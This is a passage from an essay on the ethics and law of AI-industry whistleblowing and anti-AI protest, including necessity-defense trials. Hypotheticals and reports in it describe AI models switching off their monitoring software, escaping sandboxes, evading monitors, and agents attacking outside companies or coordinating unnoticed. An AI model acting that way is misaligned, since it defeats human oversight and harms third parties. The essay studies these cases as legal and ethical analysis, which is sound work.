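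There is a serious argument, though, that some leaks need a stronger justification than a sit-in does. Boot (2018), in *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing*, gives two reasons, both about state secrets. A sit-in leaves the disputed law in place until somebody with authority changes it, whereas a leak immediately reverses an official's decision to keep something secret. A leak can also do far more harm. During the Second World War, Morton Seligman leaked decoded Japanese naval messages to a journalist, and the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the US Navy knew details of Japan's battle plans. The article didn't mention that the Americans had broken the Japanese code, and the Japanese never worked it out. If they had, they would almost certainly have changed the code.

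Boot's point about overruling officials is much weaker when the secret belongs to an AI company. Voters elect the politicians responsible for state secrets, but not the manager who marks a test report confidential. The point about harm still applies, because some of the company's documents could help people build weapons or copy a dangerous system.

### What the theories require

The best-known conditions for whistleblowing come from the business ethicist Richard De George, who was mainly concerned with companies that sell dangerous products. A TU Delft course text lists the first three, which together make it permissible to go outside the company:

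- The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
- The employee has reported the threat to an immediate superior and concluded that the superior will do nothing effective.
- The employee has exhausted the company's other internal procedures.

Whistleblowing becomes a duty if two more conditions hold. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* explains that the employee must have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer. The employee must also have good reason to think that going public will bring the necessary change and that the chance of success is worth the personal risk.

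These conditions discourage employees from going to the press over a misunderstanding, and they don't oblige anyone to sacrifice a career when doing so would achieve nothing. But exhausting every internal procedure can take months, and it warns whoever hid the problem.

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Michael Davis argued that the usual theory doesn't fit what we know about real whistleblowers. A standard example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who opposed the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. He testified about it after seven astronauts had died, too late to prevent their deaths. In Davis's complicity theory, whistleblowers act mainly to avoid taking part in a wrong. They have a duty to reveal what they learned through their work if the organization is doing something seriously wrong and their own work will contribute to it unless they speak up. Their belief about this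 must be justified and true.

A defender of De George could reply that Boisjoly's testimony might have helped to prevent the next accident. But the complicity theory has an advantage in AI cases. An employee who relies on it doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is coming, because deceiving a regulator, for example, is wrong whether or not anyone dies. The theory is less helpful to an insider who had no part in the wrong, such as an accountant who discovers it by opening a file by mistake.

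Philosophers who write about government leaks pay more attention to how the insider discloses the information. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, Delmas (2015) calls such leaks "political vigilantism" because leakers breach state secrecy to challenge how officials use their power, but she thinks leaks can be justified. The secret should concern serious wrongdoing, or a policy the public ought to know about and debate. Leakers should normally try lawful routes first, unless they have reason to think these would be useless. They should also limit the harm by choosing recipients carefully and editing what they release.

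Delmas compares two leakers, Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden. Manning made more effort to use lawful routes but did much less to limit the harm. As an American army analyst in Iraq, she reported a suspicious set of arrests to a superior, who told her to "drop it". She then tried *The New York Times* before sending more than 750,000 documents to WikiLeaks, which, in Delmas's account, put them online unedited. Snowden didn't go to his superiors first, but he knew that earlier whistleblowers at the National Security Agency had used lawful routes and suffered retaliation. He gave his documents to journalists, who edited them with care.

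Boot's conditions for a justified leak are similar to Delmas's. The information must concern grave wrongdoing, and the leaker must first exhaust other channels and take steps to minimize harm. Boot also holds that leaking a state secret is always wrong in some respect, even when stronger reasons justify it, because it breaks a promise, violates the duties of the leaker's role and overrides elected officials. In *Pro Tanto Wrongness and the Case of Whistleblowing*, Eslami (2023) replies that one could equally say whistleblowing is always right in some respect, and thinks both claims are mistaken.

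For an insider at a company, the main obstacle to exposing a dangerous system is probably the promise of confidentiality. Delmas argues that the weight of a promise depends partly on what was promised. In an example from the television series *The Sopranos*, a gangster who promises never to reveal that his boss committed a murder has no duty to keep that promise. Most confidentiality agreements protect legitimate secrets and deserve respect, but an agreement deserves much less when a company uses it to hide a danger.

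Kumar and Santoro set out the clearest rules about evidence in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*. Insiders must not disclose anything they know to be false or can't adequately support, and they should be as informative as possible for their audience. The information must also serve the public interest, for example by revealing an injustice that its victims don't know about. Kumar and Santoro think that disclosure is unjustified if the organization already has a procedure for such concerns, but may be justified if senior people are complicit or the procedure is inadequate. Unlike some other writers, they allow insiders to stay anonymous when the law doesn't protect them from retaliation.

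Their test of motive is more doubtful. An insider passes this "harm test" if they expect to risk more than they stand to gain. But the US government awarded the banker Bradley Birkenfeld $104 million for exposing financial crime at his bank. An insider who expects a reward that large could fail the test, even though a more selfless colleague would reveal the same facts. Kumar and Santoro accept that selfish disclosures can do good, so the test seems better suited to judging the insider than the disclosure.

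| Theory | Evidence | Internal reporting | Recipient | Limits on what to disclose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| De George | Convincing documents, if there is to be a duty | Required, up to the board if possible | The public | None stated |
| Davis | Enough for a justified belief, which must also be true | No fixed procedure | The public or someone who represents it | None stated |
| Delmas | Must concern serious wrongdoing or a policy the public should debate | Lawful routes first, unless useless | Chosen with care, such as journalists who will edit | Edit out what could endanger people |
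| Boot | Must concern grave wrongdoing | Other channels first | Oversight bodies before the press | Minimize harm |
| Kumar and Santoro | Must survive fact-checking | Required if the procedure works | Anyone to whom the information is relevant | Nothing false or unsupported |

### Two leaks under the Official Secrets Act

David Shayler, a former officer of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave journalists 30 documents about intelligence and security. Prosecutors charged him under the Official Secrets Act 1989, and the trial judge ruled that the Act allowed no necessity defense. In September 2001 the Court of Appeal disagreed and held that the defense was available in principle, according to the Law Gazette. Shayler said he had acted to protect the public, but he still couldn't use the defense because he couldn't identify what was about to put anyone's life in danger, as e-lawresources'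 *R v Shayler* explains.

Shayler also wanted to argue that his disclosures were in the public interest. The House of Lords held in *R v David Michael Shayler* (2002) that the Act has no such defense and that the lack of one is compatible with the right to free expression. The judges reasoned that a former officer can ask for official permission to disclose information and challenge a refusal in court. If the court upholds the refusal, the officer has to accept it. Shayler was convicted and sentenced to six months in prison in November 2002, according to Index on Censorship.

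Katharine Gun was a translator at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. In early 2003, the American National Security Agency asked GCHQ to help bug other countries' delegations to the United Nations, to put political pressure on them before the invasion of Iraq. Gun passed the e-mail containing the request to a friend, and it later reached *The Observer*, according to Press Gazette's *Get rid of the Official Secrets Act, says NUJ* (2004). She admitted leaking it, but prosecutors dropped the case in February 2004.

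According to Hansard (2004), the official record of debates, the government told Parliament that Gun had clearly breached the Act on the face of it, but that prosecutors couldn't disprove her necessity defense on the facts of her case. Many people suspected that the Attorney General had stopped the case because of what a trial would reveal. The government denied that the decision had anything to do with his advice on whether the war was legal.

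Gun's case supports leakers less than it seems to, because no judge or jury decided that her leak was necessary. The burden of proof helped her a great deal, because English prosecutors, unlike Californian ones, have to disprove necessity once a defendant has presented some evidence of it. But she also had a better claim than Shayler on the facts. She leaked one e-mail about a particular operation shortly before a war, while he leaked 30 documents and couldn't identify a specific threat.

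An American who leaked classified information would have a harder time than either of them. *The Public Interest Defense* (Thoelecke, 2026) explains that a leaker's motive is irrelevant under the Espionage Act. Most work at AI companies isn't classified, so an employee who leaks a safety test is more likely to be fired or sued for breach of contract than prosecuted under the Act.

### Resigning, warning and releasing documents

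In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI made departing employees choose between promising never to criticize the company and risking shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had left without signing and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI abandoned the terms after the report. A promise has little moral force when a company obtains it by threatening to take back earned pay, and a promise never to criticize covers opinions as well as secrets.

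The following month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements about risk, set up anonymous ways to report concerns, and allow open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate internal process if one exists. This is close to De George's view, except that they wanted the anonymous reports to go to regulators and independent experts as well as the company's board.

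The best-known departures of autumn 2026 didn't involve leaked documents. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He announced his resignation in a short post on X, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that the post received 104 million views.

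David Robinson gave a more specific warning. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an October essay in *The Atlantic*, he argued that the company's practice of releasing systems and then fixing the problems that appear "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

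An insider needs no special justification to resign, because nobody has a duty to keep working for a company they think is dangerous. An insider who gives a general warning needs to be honest and have reasonable grounds, but can do it without revealing anything confidential. Releasing documents breaks a confidence, so it needs the kind of justification that De George and Delmas describe.

The acts that are easiest to justify also give outsiders the least to check. A reader can't tell from Coxon's post whether he saw something alarming inside Anthropic or drew a gloomy conclusion from public facts. It helps that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Robinson's argument is easier to assess because it concerns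 a general practice that outsiders can observe. But neither man's warning would let a regulator identify a particular hidden test and demand to see it.

The three safety researchers OpenAI fired, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, are a harder case. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. In an open letter on October 8, they denied mishandling anything and said the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI called their actions a "significant breach of trust" and said it hadn't fired them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

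If the researchers did share something, their choice of recipient might count in their favor, because an expert group can check a technical claim without making it public. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) notes that in the first days after the firings, OpenAI hadn't said what information was involved or who received it. We can't settle a case under any of the theories without those facts.

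On the day the three published their letter, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio posted an appeal titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". Davis's theory partly supports this advice, since people who leave stop contributing new work to something they think is wrong. Losing many safety-minded researchers might also slow a company down. But a company that hides a test result can be caught only if someone inside sees it and objects, and the people most likely to object are the ones Bengio wants to leave. His advice therefore makes most sense for employees who doubt they could expose or change anything by staying.

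### A withheld test result

Suppose an AI company finds that its new model switches off the software that monitors it in 4 of 100 test runs. The law requires the company to send every serious safety finding to a regulator. An employee comes across the test report and an e-mail in which a manager tells the team to leave the report out of the company's submission.

There could be an innocent explanation. The test might have been faulty, and the company might have sent the regulator a corrected version a week later. Asking a trusted colleague would often clear this up, which is a better reason than loyalty for starting inside the company. That reason doesn't apply if asking would give the manager a chance to delete the evidence. The philosopher Sissela Bok, whom Kumar and Santoro quote, allows insiders to skip the usual channels when there is no time for them or when the institution would silence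 anyone who used them.

De George's first condition is hard to apply here because the report shows that the model has a dangerous fault, but not that it will do the public serious and considerable harm. On a strict reading, the employee may have to stay silent because nobody can be sure how bad the fault is, even though judging that is the regulator's job. It is more sensible to read the condition as covering a serious risk of harm. The employee would then have to take the matter to a superior and, if necessary, to the board. If neither acted, the employee would probably have a duty to report the fault to the regulator, because the employee has documents and the regulator has the power to act.

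In Davis's theory, the wrong is misleading the regulator, so the size of the danger matters less. An employee who helped prepare the submission has a clear duty to speak up. A salesperson who persuades customers to trust the model might have one too, but is less closely connected to the wrong. If the company did send a corrected result, the employee has no duty, however reasonable it was to believe that it hadn't.

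Delmas and Boot are mostly concerned with people who bypass the authorities, so they would hardly count telling the regulator as a leak. Boot's worry about democracy even counts against the company in this example, because elected lawmakers decided that the regulator should see such results and the manager overruled them.

Kumar and Santoro's rules on evidence favor sending the report and the e-mail together, because the report alone doesn't show that anyone withheld it. Kumar and Santoro also think disclosure is required when nobody else has the information. This rule is less helpful here, since the whole team knows about the test, and each member could stay silent while hoping that someone else will report it.

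All five theories can support telling the regulator, and whistleblower statutes may protect an employee who does. They demand more from someone who goes to the press. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the US Public Health Service, filed two official protests about the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. When the protests failed, he gave the story to a newspaper, and the government didn't take him to court, according to Delmas. An employee could likewise go to the press if the regulator ignored the report. But if the regulator investigated properly and found the fault harmless, the employee would have much less reason to go further, because an independent body would have rejected the claim after checking it.

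### When the document is itself dangerous

The file might also contain the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, or a detailed account of how the model helped someone design a weapon. The employee can still tell the regulator, which doesn't need the weights to see that the company withheld a result. But publishing the whole file would be wrong, even if the regulator had ignored the warning. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, even if the company switches off its own system. Nobody can recall downloaded copies, so an employee who feared that the company would lose control of the model would be causing that loss permanently.

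De George's five conditions could all be met in this case, and none expressly forbids publishing the entire file. He was thinking of products like unsafe cars, and a newspaper can describe a faulty fuel tank without giving anyone the means to hurt people. A defender could say that his theory is meant to prevent harm, so it rules out a disclosure that would cause more harm. The complicity theory needs a similar limit, because people shouldn't avoid taking part in one wrong by contributing to a worse one.

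Delmas and Boot address the problem directly by requiring leakers to minimize harm. The employee could leave out the weights and the weapon details and, if the regulator had failed to act, give journalists the e-mail and a summary of the result. Kumar and Santoro's rule that insiders should be as informative as possible seems to favor disclosing more, but they explain this in terms of relevance to the audience, and newspaper readers would learn nothing useful from the billions of numbers that make up the weights.

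Editing doesn't always work, however. If the hidden result is that the model gives accurate help with a weapon, the best proof is the help itself. Without it, the public has to trust the employee, and the company can deny the claim. An independent expert with permission to handle such material could read the full report and confirm what it shows. This would convince fewer people than publication, but some doubt is worth accepting to avoid handing out instructions for a weapon.

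The employee may also be unable to tell which details are dangerous. The political theorist Rahul Sagar argues that leakers rarely know enough about a secret's context to foresee the effects of revealing it. Kumar and Santoro reply that this is true of every choice made under uncertainty, so Sagar's objection would rule out all disclosure. They are right about ordinary misconduct, where a mistake may embarrass the wrong person. But a software engineer may have no idea which detail a weapons maker is missing, and the *Chicago Tribune* story shows that an article can reveal more than its writer intends. The unilateralist's curse adds to the danger if hundreds of employees can open the file, because the least careful of them could release it even if all the others chose not to.

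A necessity defense would be very unlikely to protect an employee who published the whole file, because publishing it would probably create a greater danger than it avoided.

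## Can AI danger be shown to a court as an imminent harm?

A court hearing a necessity defense has to ask how soon the harm was going to happen. That question is awkward for AI protesters because most of them fear a catastrophe at some unknown date in the next few years. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, was the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco for blockading an AI company, and she planned to argue necessity.

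### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Stop AI had chosen this defense before the blockade that led to her trial. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, were due in court in January 2025 over three protests in September and October 2024. Stop AI announced that they would argue that their actions were justified "because OpenAI is building something that could kill everyone."

On Saturday, February 22, 2025, the group went back to OpenAI's headquarters. The offices were closed, according to KQED. Reichstadter claimed a right to "take nonviolent direct action to stop an imminent threat", then chained the front doors shut. Kaufmyn and others sat down in front of them. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business After Chaining Doors* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the police, and that officers told the protesters they were on private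 property but could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain.

Kaufmyn, Kirchner and Reichstadter admitted blocking the business and said they were going to court partly to publicize their cause. In November 2025 a member of their defense team served a subpoena on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, while he was on stage at a San Francisco theater. Reichstadter wanted him to testify that he was "consciously endangering the existence of humanity". On November 21 Judge Maria Evangelista left the trial judge to decide whether Altman had to appear. The trial had been due to begin that day but was moved to December 5 (Levy, 2025), and later to the end of January.

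Kirchner missed the November hearing and then disappeared, after police had warned that he might be a violent threat to OpenAI. Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026. Gazetteer SF reported that a judge had quashed the Altman subpoena in December, though Kaufmyn hoped to issue it again. On the opening morning, she still didn't know whether the judge would allow the necessity defense. She guessed that the trial would last ten days if he did and less if he didn't.

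Altman's testimony might not have helped her much. He could have confirmed his own warnings about AI, but a prosecutor would have asked him whether a catastrophe was about to happen that Saturday, and he would almost certainly have said no.

The San Francisco District Attorney announced on June 9, 2026 that the jury had convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespass with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at the scene of a riot. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said that Judge Michael Begert had dismissed the business interference charge "because of first amendment issues", according to Gazetteer SF. She presumably meant the first count, since its statute exempts constitutionally protected activity. A dismissal on free speech grounds has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

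Kaufmyn received 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, and an order to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could work off her fines and fees with 128 hours of community service. She began her sentence in August and was probably the first person sentenced to jail for protesting against AI development. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* called her probably the first person jailed for it, but Reichstadter had already spent time in jail in December 2025 after allegedly breaking an order to keep away from OpenAI.

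### Did the jury consider necessity?

The published accounts don't make clear whether Begert let the jury consider necessity. An Israeli news story, ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026), reported that the fear of AI had not convinced the jury that breaking the law was justified. This implies that jurors could have acquitted her on that ground, but it may just be the journalist's way of describing a guilty verdict. The prosecutors' statement doesn't mention necessity.

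A better clue is that Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness. The jury presumably heard him, because Kaufmyn said the verdict surprised her given what he had told the court. His knowledge of AI was irrelevant to whether Kaufmyn sat in front of a door, so a judge who had already ruled out necessity would normally have excluded his testimony.

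This makes it fairly likely that necessity was still at issue when Russell testified. But a judge can admit evidence about a defendant's reasons and, after hearing it all, decline to instruct the jury on necessity. Local News Matters reported that in another San Francisco trial, two people charged over a Gaza protest on the Golden Gate Bridge testified that necessity justified their actions, but their testimony didn't settle how the jury could use it either.

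Stop AI had predicted that this would be the first jury to be asked about the threat of extinction from AI. If Begert let the jurors consider the necessity defense, they found at least one element unproved, but nobody outside the jury room knows which. They might have accepted that the danger was imminent but decided that a locked door on a Saturday did nothing to prevent it. If Begert didn't let them consider the defense, the verdict means only that Kaufmyn blocked the doors and wouldn't leave.

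Kaufmyn might have had a second defense. Less than six weeks before her verdict, the appeals court in Wayne Hsiung's farm rescue case ruled that an honest but mistaken belief in necessity can be a defense to some charges. As Simpson explains, these include trespass with intent to interfere with a business, one of the charges on which Kaufmyn was convicted. No published account of her trial mentions her lawyer raising this ruling.

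There was some evidence for such a defense. Reichstadter claimed a right of necessity in front of the doors, and Stop AI had announced a necessity defense for its earlier protests more than a month before. But Kirchner used a bullhorn that day to invite people to join "this act of civil disobedience", which suggests Kirchner knew it was illegal. Two lawyers had advised Hsiung in writing, but there is no report that Kaufmyn received such advice. The defense probably wouldn't have covered her refusal to disperse in any case.

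### Extinction testimony in *Musk v. OpenAI*

A judge did rule on extinction testimony in another trial that spring, where Russell was again the witness. Elon Musk, who cofounded OpenAI in 2015, was suing the company and his former partners in federal court in Oakland. He accused them of looting a nonprofit by turning it into a for-profit business.

On April 30, 2026, before the jurors came in, the lawyers argued about what Russell could tell them. Musk's side wanted him to describe the gravest risks of AI, and KQED's *Are Elon Musk and OpenAI Fighting an AI Arms Race?* reports that one of Musk's lawyers told the judge "we could all die". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers replied that it was ironic for Musk to be building a company in the same field despite these risks. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* reports that she sided with OpenAI and excluded extinction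 scenarios, but said Russell could testify to "the risks I've found credible".

The jury still heard some talk of danger. According to SecurityWeek, Russell told the court that the first company to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that surpasses people at many tasks) would have a very big advantage over everyone else.

The ruling doesn't mean that a criminal court should exclude the same testimony. Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less likely. Musk claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the jury needed to know what the founders had promised and who had profited. The answers would be the same whether the chance of extinction was 1% or 50%. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) similarly argued that the testimony Russell did give left the central legal question unanswered.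 Judges can also exclude evidence of slight relevance if it is likely to distract or inflame a jury, and testimony about human extinction is very likely to distract one.

Musk's lawyers could argue that the danger of AI was somewhat relevant, because the founders had said they wanted to develop the technology safely and jurors might understand that promise better if they knew what the founders feared. But jurors could learn this without deciding whether the founders were right. The danger did not affect the outcome, because the jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late, as Local News Matters reported.

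In a necessity trial, by contrast, the jury has to decide whether there was an emergency, so it needs evidence about the danger. Gonzalez Rogers's insistence on credible risks in her ruling could still apply, because a judge in a criminal trial also screens expert evidence and might well reject a prediction about unbuilt systems as speculation.

### What a defendant could offer now

An AI protester tried today would have more evidence than Kaufmyn had when she sat down outside OpenAI. The developers' own statements are probably the easiest to explain to a jury. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined many scientists in signing a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A prosecutor will struggle to call the fear irrational when Altman, the chief executive of the blockaded company, has signed that statement.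 The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI called Russell a doomer in court although Altman had signed the same extinction warning.

The statement therefore helps to show that the defendant's belief was honest, that a reasonable person could share it, and that the feared harm is serious. But it gives no indication of when the harm might come, and the comparison with nuclear war doesn't help a defendant. Nuclear war has been a real danger for decades, and American courts have generally refused to treat it as an emergency that justifies trespass.

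Hearsay rules create another difficulty. OpenAI isn't a party to the prosecution of someone who blocks its doors, so a court may refuse to accept Altman's past remarks as proof that AI is dangerous. The defendant can still use the remarks to explain their own fear. This is a good reason to subpoena Altman, because if he repeats his warnings under oath, the jury can consider them as evidence of the danger itself.

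The companies have also made reassuring statements. Democracy Now! noted in August 2026 that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, but only from "very low" to "low". Connor Leahy, who runs the American branch of the campaign group ControlAI, told the program that such ratings are marketing. He may be right, but a defendant who makes this argument to a jury will have to explain why the companies' warnings aren't marketing too. One answer is that people are more believable when they admit something that damages them, although telling investors that a product may become powerful enough to threaten humanity may also help a company's business.

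Expert estimates are weaker evidence of imminence than activists tend to assume. Stop AI's members often cite Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent the methods behind modern AI and who has put the chance that it wipes us out at 20%. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5%, but their answers varied enormously. A defendant can use these numbers to show that informed people take the danger seriously, which helps to show that the fear is reasonable, but a prosecutor can use the wide spread to show that nobody knows how likely the outcome is.

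A low probability shouldn't defeat the necessity defense by itself. Someone who pulls a child out of the road has acted in an emergency even if the car would probably have missed. So when the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction requires "an emergency to prevent a significant bodily harm", it is sensible to read that as covering a serious risk of harm.

The timing is much harder to show. If Hinton's 20% chance of extinction were spread evenly over the next ten years, the chance on any particular day would be about 1 in 18,000. With eight billion people alive, that is roughly 440,000 expected deaths a day, and someone who reasons in expected deaths will find it absurd to worry about a trespass. But a court that requires imminence asks whether the harm was about to happen, and a harm with a 1-in-18,000 chance of happening today isn't about to happen in any ordinary sense.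 If the risk grows as the systems improve, as most people who fear extinction expect, today's chance would be even lower.

Kaufmyn told reporters in November 2025 that there was a "credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". To a court, even one year is a long time to find another way of preventing the harm, and a prosecutor could read her remark to the jury as an admission that the harm wasn't imminent.

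In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Leahy was apparently describing this breach when he told Democracy Now! that agents had escaped from a secure environment and attacked another company without human oversight. He also said that a group of agents had worked together inside OpenAI's network for months before anyone noticed. Because he is a campaigner, a defendant would need OpenAI's logs or an engineer's testimony to prove this second claim.

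The breach is the best new evidence for a future defendant, because a prosecutor can no longer say that AI agents attack outsiders only in films or laboratory tests. It supports the claim that a similar attack is a real possibility, which makes the defendant's belief more reasonable. However, Leahy himself said that the damage was very small, and it was far short of extinction. The breach also doesn't show that another one was imminent when the defendant acted. It helps Kaufmyn little, because a jury judges a defendant's belief at the time of the act, and the breach came 17 months after the blockade.

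Evidence that AI systems are hard to monitor could also help show a court that the harm is imminent. For example, a government laboratory might tell the newest models to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, and find that they often evade the program monitoring them.

A result like that would help a defendant answer the objection that the company would notice a dangerous system and stop it in time. It wouldn't show that any system in use was about to do harm, because the models in the test were following instructions. It would also make imminence harder to prove. If dangerous behavior becomes harder to see, a protester outside the company may miss it too and have nothing specific to show the court, and a lack of evidence doesn't prove that an attack is coming.

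Kaufmyn could have avoided forecasts by relying on harms that are already happening. Speaking from jail, she blamed AI for surveillance, lost jobs, suicides, homicides and deaths in Gaza. It is easier to show when these harms occur, and some are certainly grave enough. But she would have had to connect them to the doors she blocked, and a jury that hears several reasons for a protest may doubt that any of them was an emergency.

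### Why courts want more than a forecast

The imminence requirement ensures that there is no time to get help lawfully. It also makes the danger easier to verify, because a harm that is about to happen usually leaves signs that other people can check, such as smoke from a burning house.

Kenneth Ward, who shut off an oil pipeline, dealt with the problem of time by arguing that imminence depends on when the last chance to prevent the harm passes. Reichstadter made a similar argument about AI when he wrote that "we do not know which day will be the last" before the opportunity is gone. He also said that the companies were pushing everyone toward a cliff and that "no one knows how close that edge is".

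A protester can reasonably use the comparison with a cliff to argue that an unknown date is no reason to wait. If a driver is heading for a cliff in thick fog, a passenger shouldn't wait until the edge is visible before grabbing the wheel. Not knowing where the edge is makes stopping more urgent, even though the car might have another mile to go.

But the passenger in Reichstadter's comparison knows there is a cliff ahead and is unsure only how far away it is. Experts disagree about whether AI companies are heading toward a catastrophe, and about whether the companies could stop once they saw it coming. A jury would have to resolve those questions too. Reichstadter's argument would also apply equally well tomorrow and next month, so, like Ward's, it would permit action at any time.

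A protester would have a better chance in a state whose law doesn't separately require imminence, such as Washington. The jury would still have to decide whether the danger was real, but it wouldn't have to find that the catastrophe was imminent.

### An operator who stops an attack

Imagine a software company runs an AI agent for its customers, and at 2 a.m. the agent starts attacking a hospital's network. The operator on duty sees the attack in the logs and calls the hospital, where a nurse confirms that patient records are disappearing. Only a manager is allowed to shut the agent down, and the operator can't reach one by phone. The operator shuts it down anyway, and a prosecutor charges the operator with disrupting a computer service without permission.

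The table compares this with a blockade against future superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at practically everything. It uses California's six elements.

| Element | Blockade against future superintelligence | Operator who stops the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency | A forecast, with no agreed date | An attack under way |
| No adequate legal alternative | Months or years in which to campaign or sue | Nobody with authority answers in time |
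| No greater danger created | Usually easy to show | Depends on who else relies on the agent |
| Actual belief in necessity | Public statements and willingness to go to jail | The phone calls, and the decision to act at once |
| Reasonable belief | Some experts agree and others don't | Logs and a witness that anyone can check |
| No substantial contribution to the emergency | Usually easy to show | Doubtful if the operator's own mistake started the attack |

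The protester does better than the operator on two of the six elements, because sitting in a doorway rarely endangers anyone and most protesters have never worked on the systems they fear. But a defendant has to prove every element, so doing well on these two can't make up for weak evidence of an emergency.

Most of the protester's evidence is about AI in general, while the operator's is about one agent on one night. A jury can look at the logs, hear the nurse, and decide what was happening at 2 a.m. without taking any position on the future of AI. Even an expert who thinks fears of extinction are nonsense could testify for the operator.

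Planning also counts against the protester. Hsiung's trial judge saw "some inherent conflict" between claiming an immediate danger and organizing an event to combat it, according to the transcript in the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Necessity Ruling from Vol. 10* (2025). A blockade with a chain, a bullhorn and a prepared speech is open to that objection, which the operator doesn't face.

Whether someone has a lawful alternative is closely tied to how much time they have. The protester had time to act lawfully, and the lawful options are growing. Nagle (2026), in *Just the Docs*, reports that four nonprofits sued five AI companies in November 2026 to freeze development of their most advanced systems. The operator could in theory wait for a manager or ask a court for an order in the morning, but the hospital needs its records before then.

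The operator could still lose. If the agent also schedules ambulances for another city, shutting it down might create a greater danger than the one it prevents, and an operator who never checked would have a poor defense. If the operator had turned off a safeguard earlier that evening to save time, a jury could find that this contributed substantially to the emergency, however well the operator behaved afterwards.

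A false alarm would be less damaging to the defense. Hospitals sometimes pay companies to look for weaknesses by attacking their networks, and the night nurse might not know about the test. If the operator had no reason to suspect a test either, it was reasonable to believe there was an emergency, and California's instruction is based on what a reasonable person would have believed. A protester can't benefit from this rule as easily, because nobody will be able to tell afterwards whether the alarm was false.

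In practice, the operator would probably never need the defense. The company would be more likely to thank an employee for stopping an attack on a hospital than to report them, and few prosecutors would want to take such a case to a jury.

### Between a forecast and an attack

Many insiders would be somewhere between the protester and the operator. If the logs show only that the agent has been exploring the hospital's network for three weeks, the danger is specific, but there is no obvious moment when it becomes an emergency. Someone who has known the whole time will have trouble explaining why they had to act tonight. Someone who discovers it tonight can say that they acted as soon as they knew, but they would still need a reason to think the attack couldn't wait until a manager was awake.

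In the most interesting case, the harm is uncertain but the last chance to prevent it comes at a known time. Suppose a safety engineer learns at 9 p.m. that the company will connect a new model to outside networks at 9 a.m. In tests that week, the model repeatedly broke out of its sandbox and attacked other machines. The engineer thinks that once the model has spread to other companies' computers, nobody will be able to remove every copy. The engineer blocks the connection without permission.

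The harm isn't imminent in the ordinary sense, since the model might behave well for months. A federal judge in the Ninth Circuit could reject the defense on that ground before trial. But the engineer has test results about a particular system and a deadline that other people can confirm, both of which Reichstadter lacked. The Hugging Face breach would also help, as evidence that an escaped model can attack outsiders.

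California's law may favor this engineer more than its reputation suggests. The judges who ruled against Hsiung defined an emergency as an unforeseen combination of circumstances that calls for immediate action. This definition requires an urgent need to act, but doesn't explicitly require the harm itself to be immediate. An engineer who learned of the launch that evening didn't foresee it and had to act before morning. A protester who has warned about superintelligence for two years doesn't fit the definition nearly as well.

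The prosecutor's best question would be about the 12 hours, which is long enough to call a board member or send the test results to a regulator. The engineer would have to explain why neither was likely to stop the launch by 9 a.m.

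## Would one person's act prevent the harm?

Even if the danger is real and the deadline firm, the engineer who blocks the launch prevents nothing if a manager restores the connection at 8 a.m. and the model goes online on schedule. Courts treat this as a question of causation. The Ninth Circuit asks whether the defendant reasonably expected the act to prevent the harm, and Minnesota courts require a direct causal connection between the act and preventing it. Philosophers similarly say that defensive force needs a reasonable chance of success.

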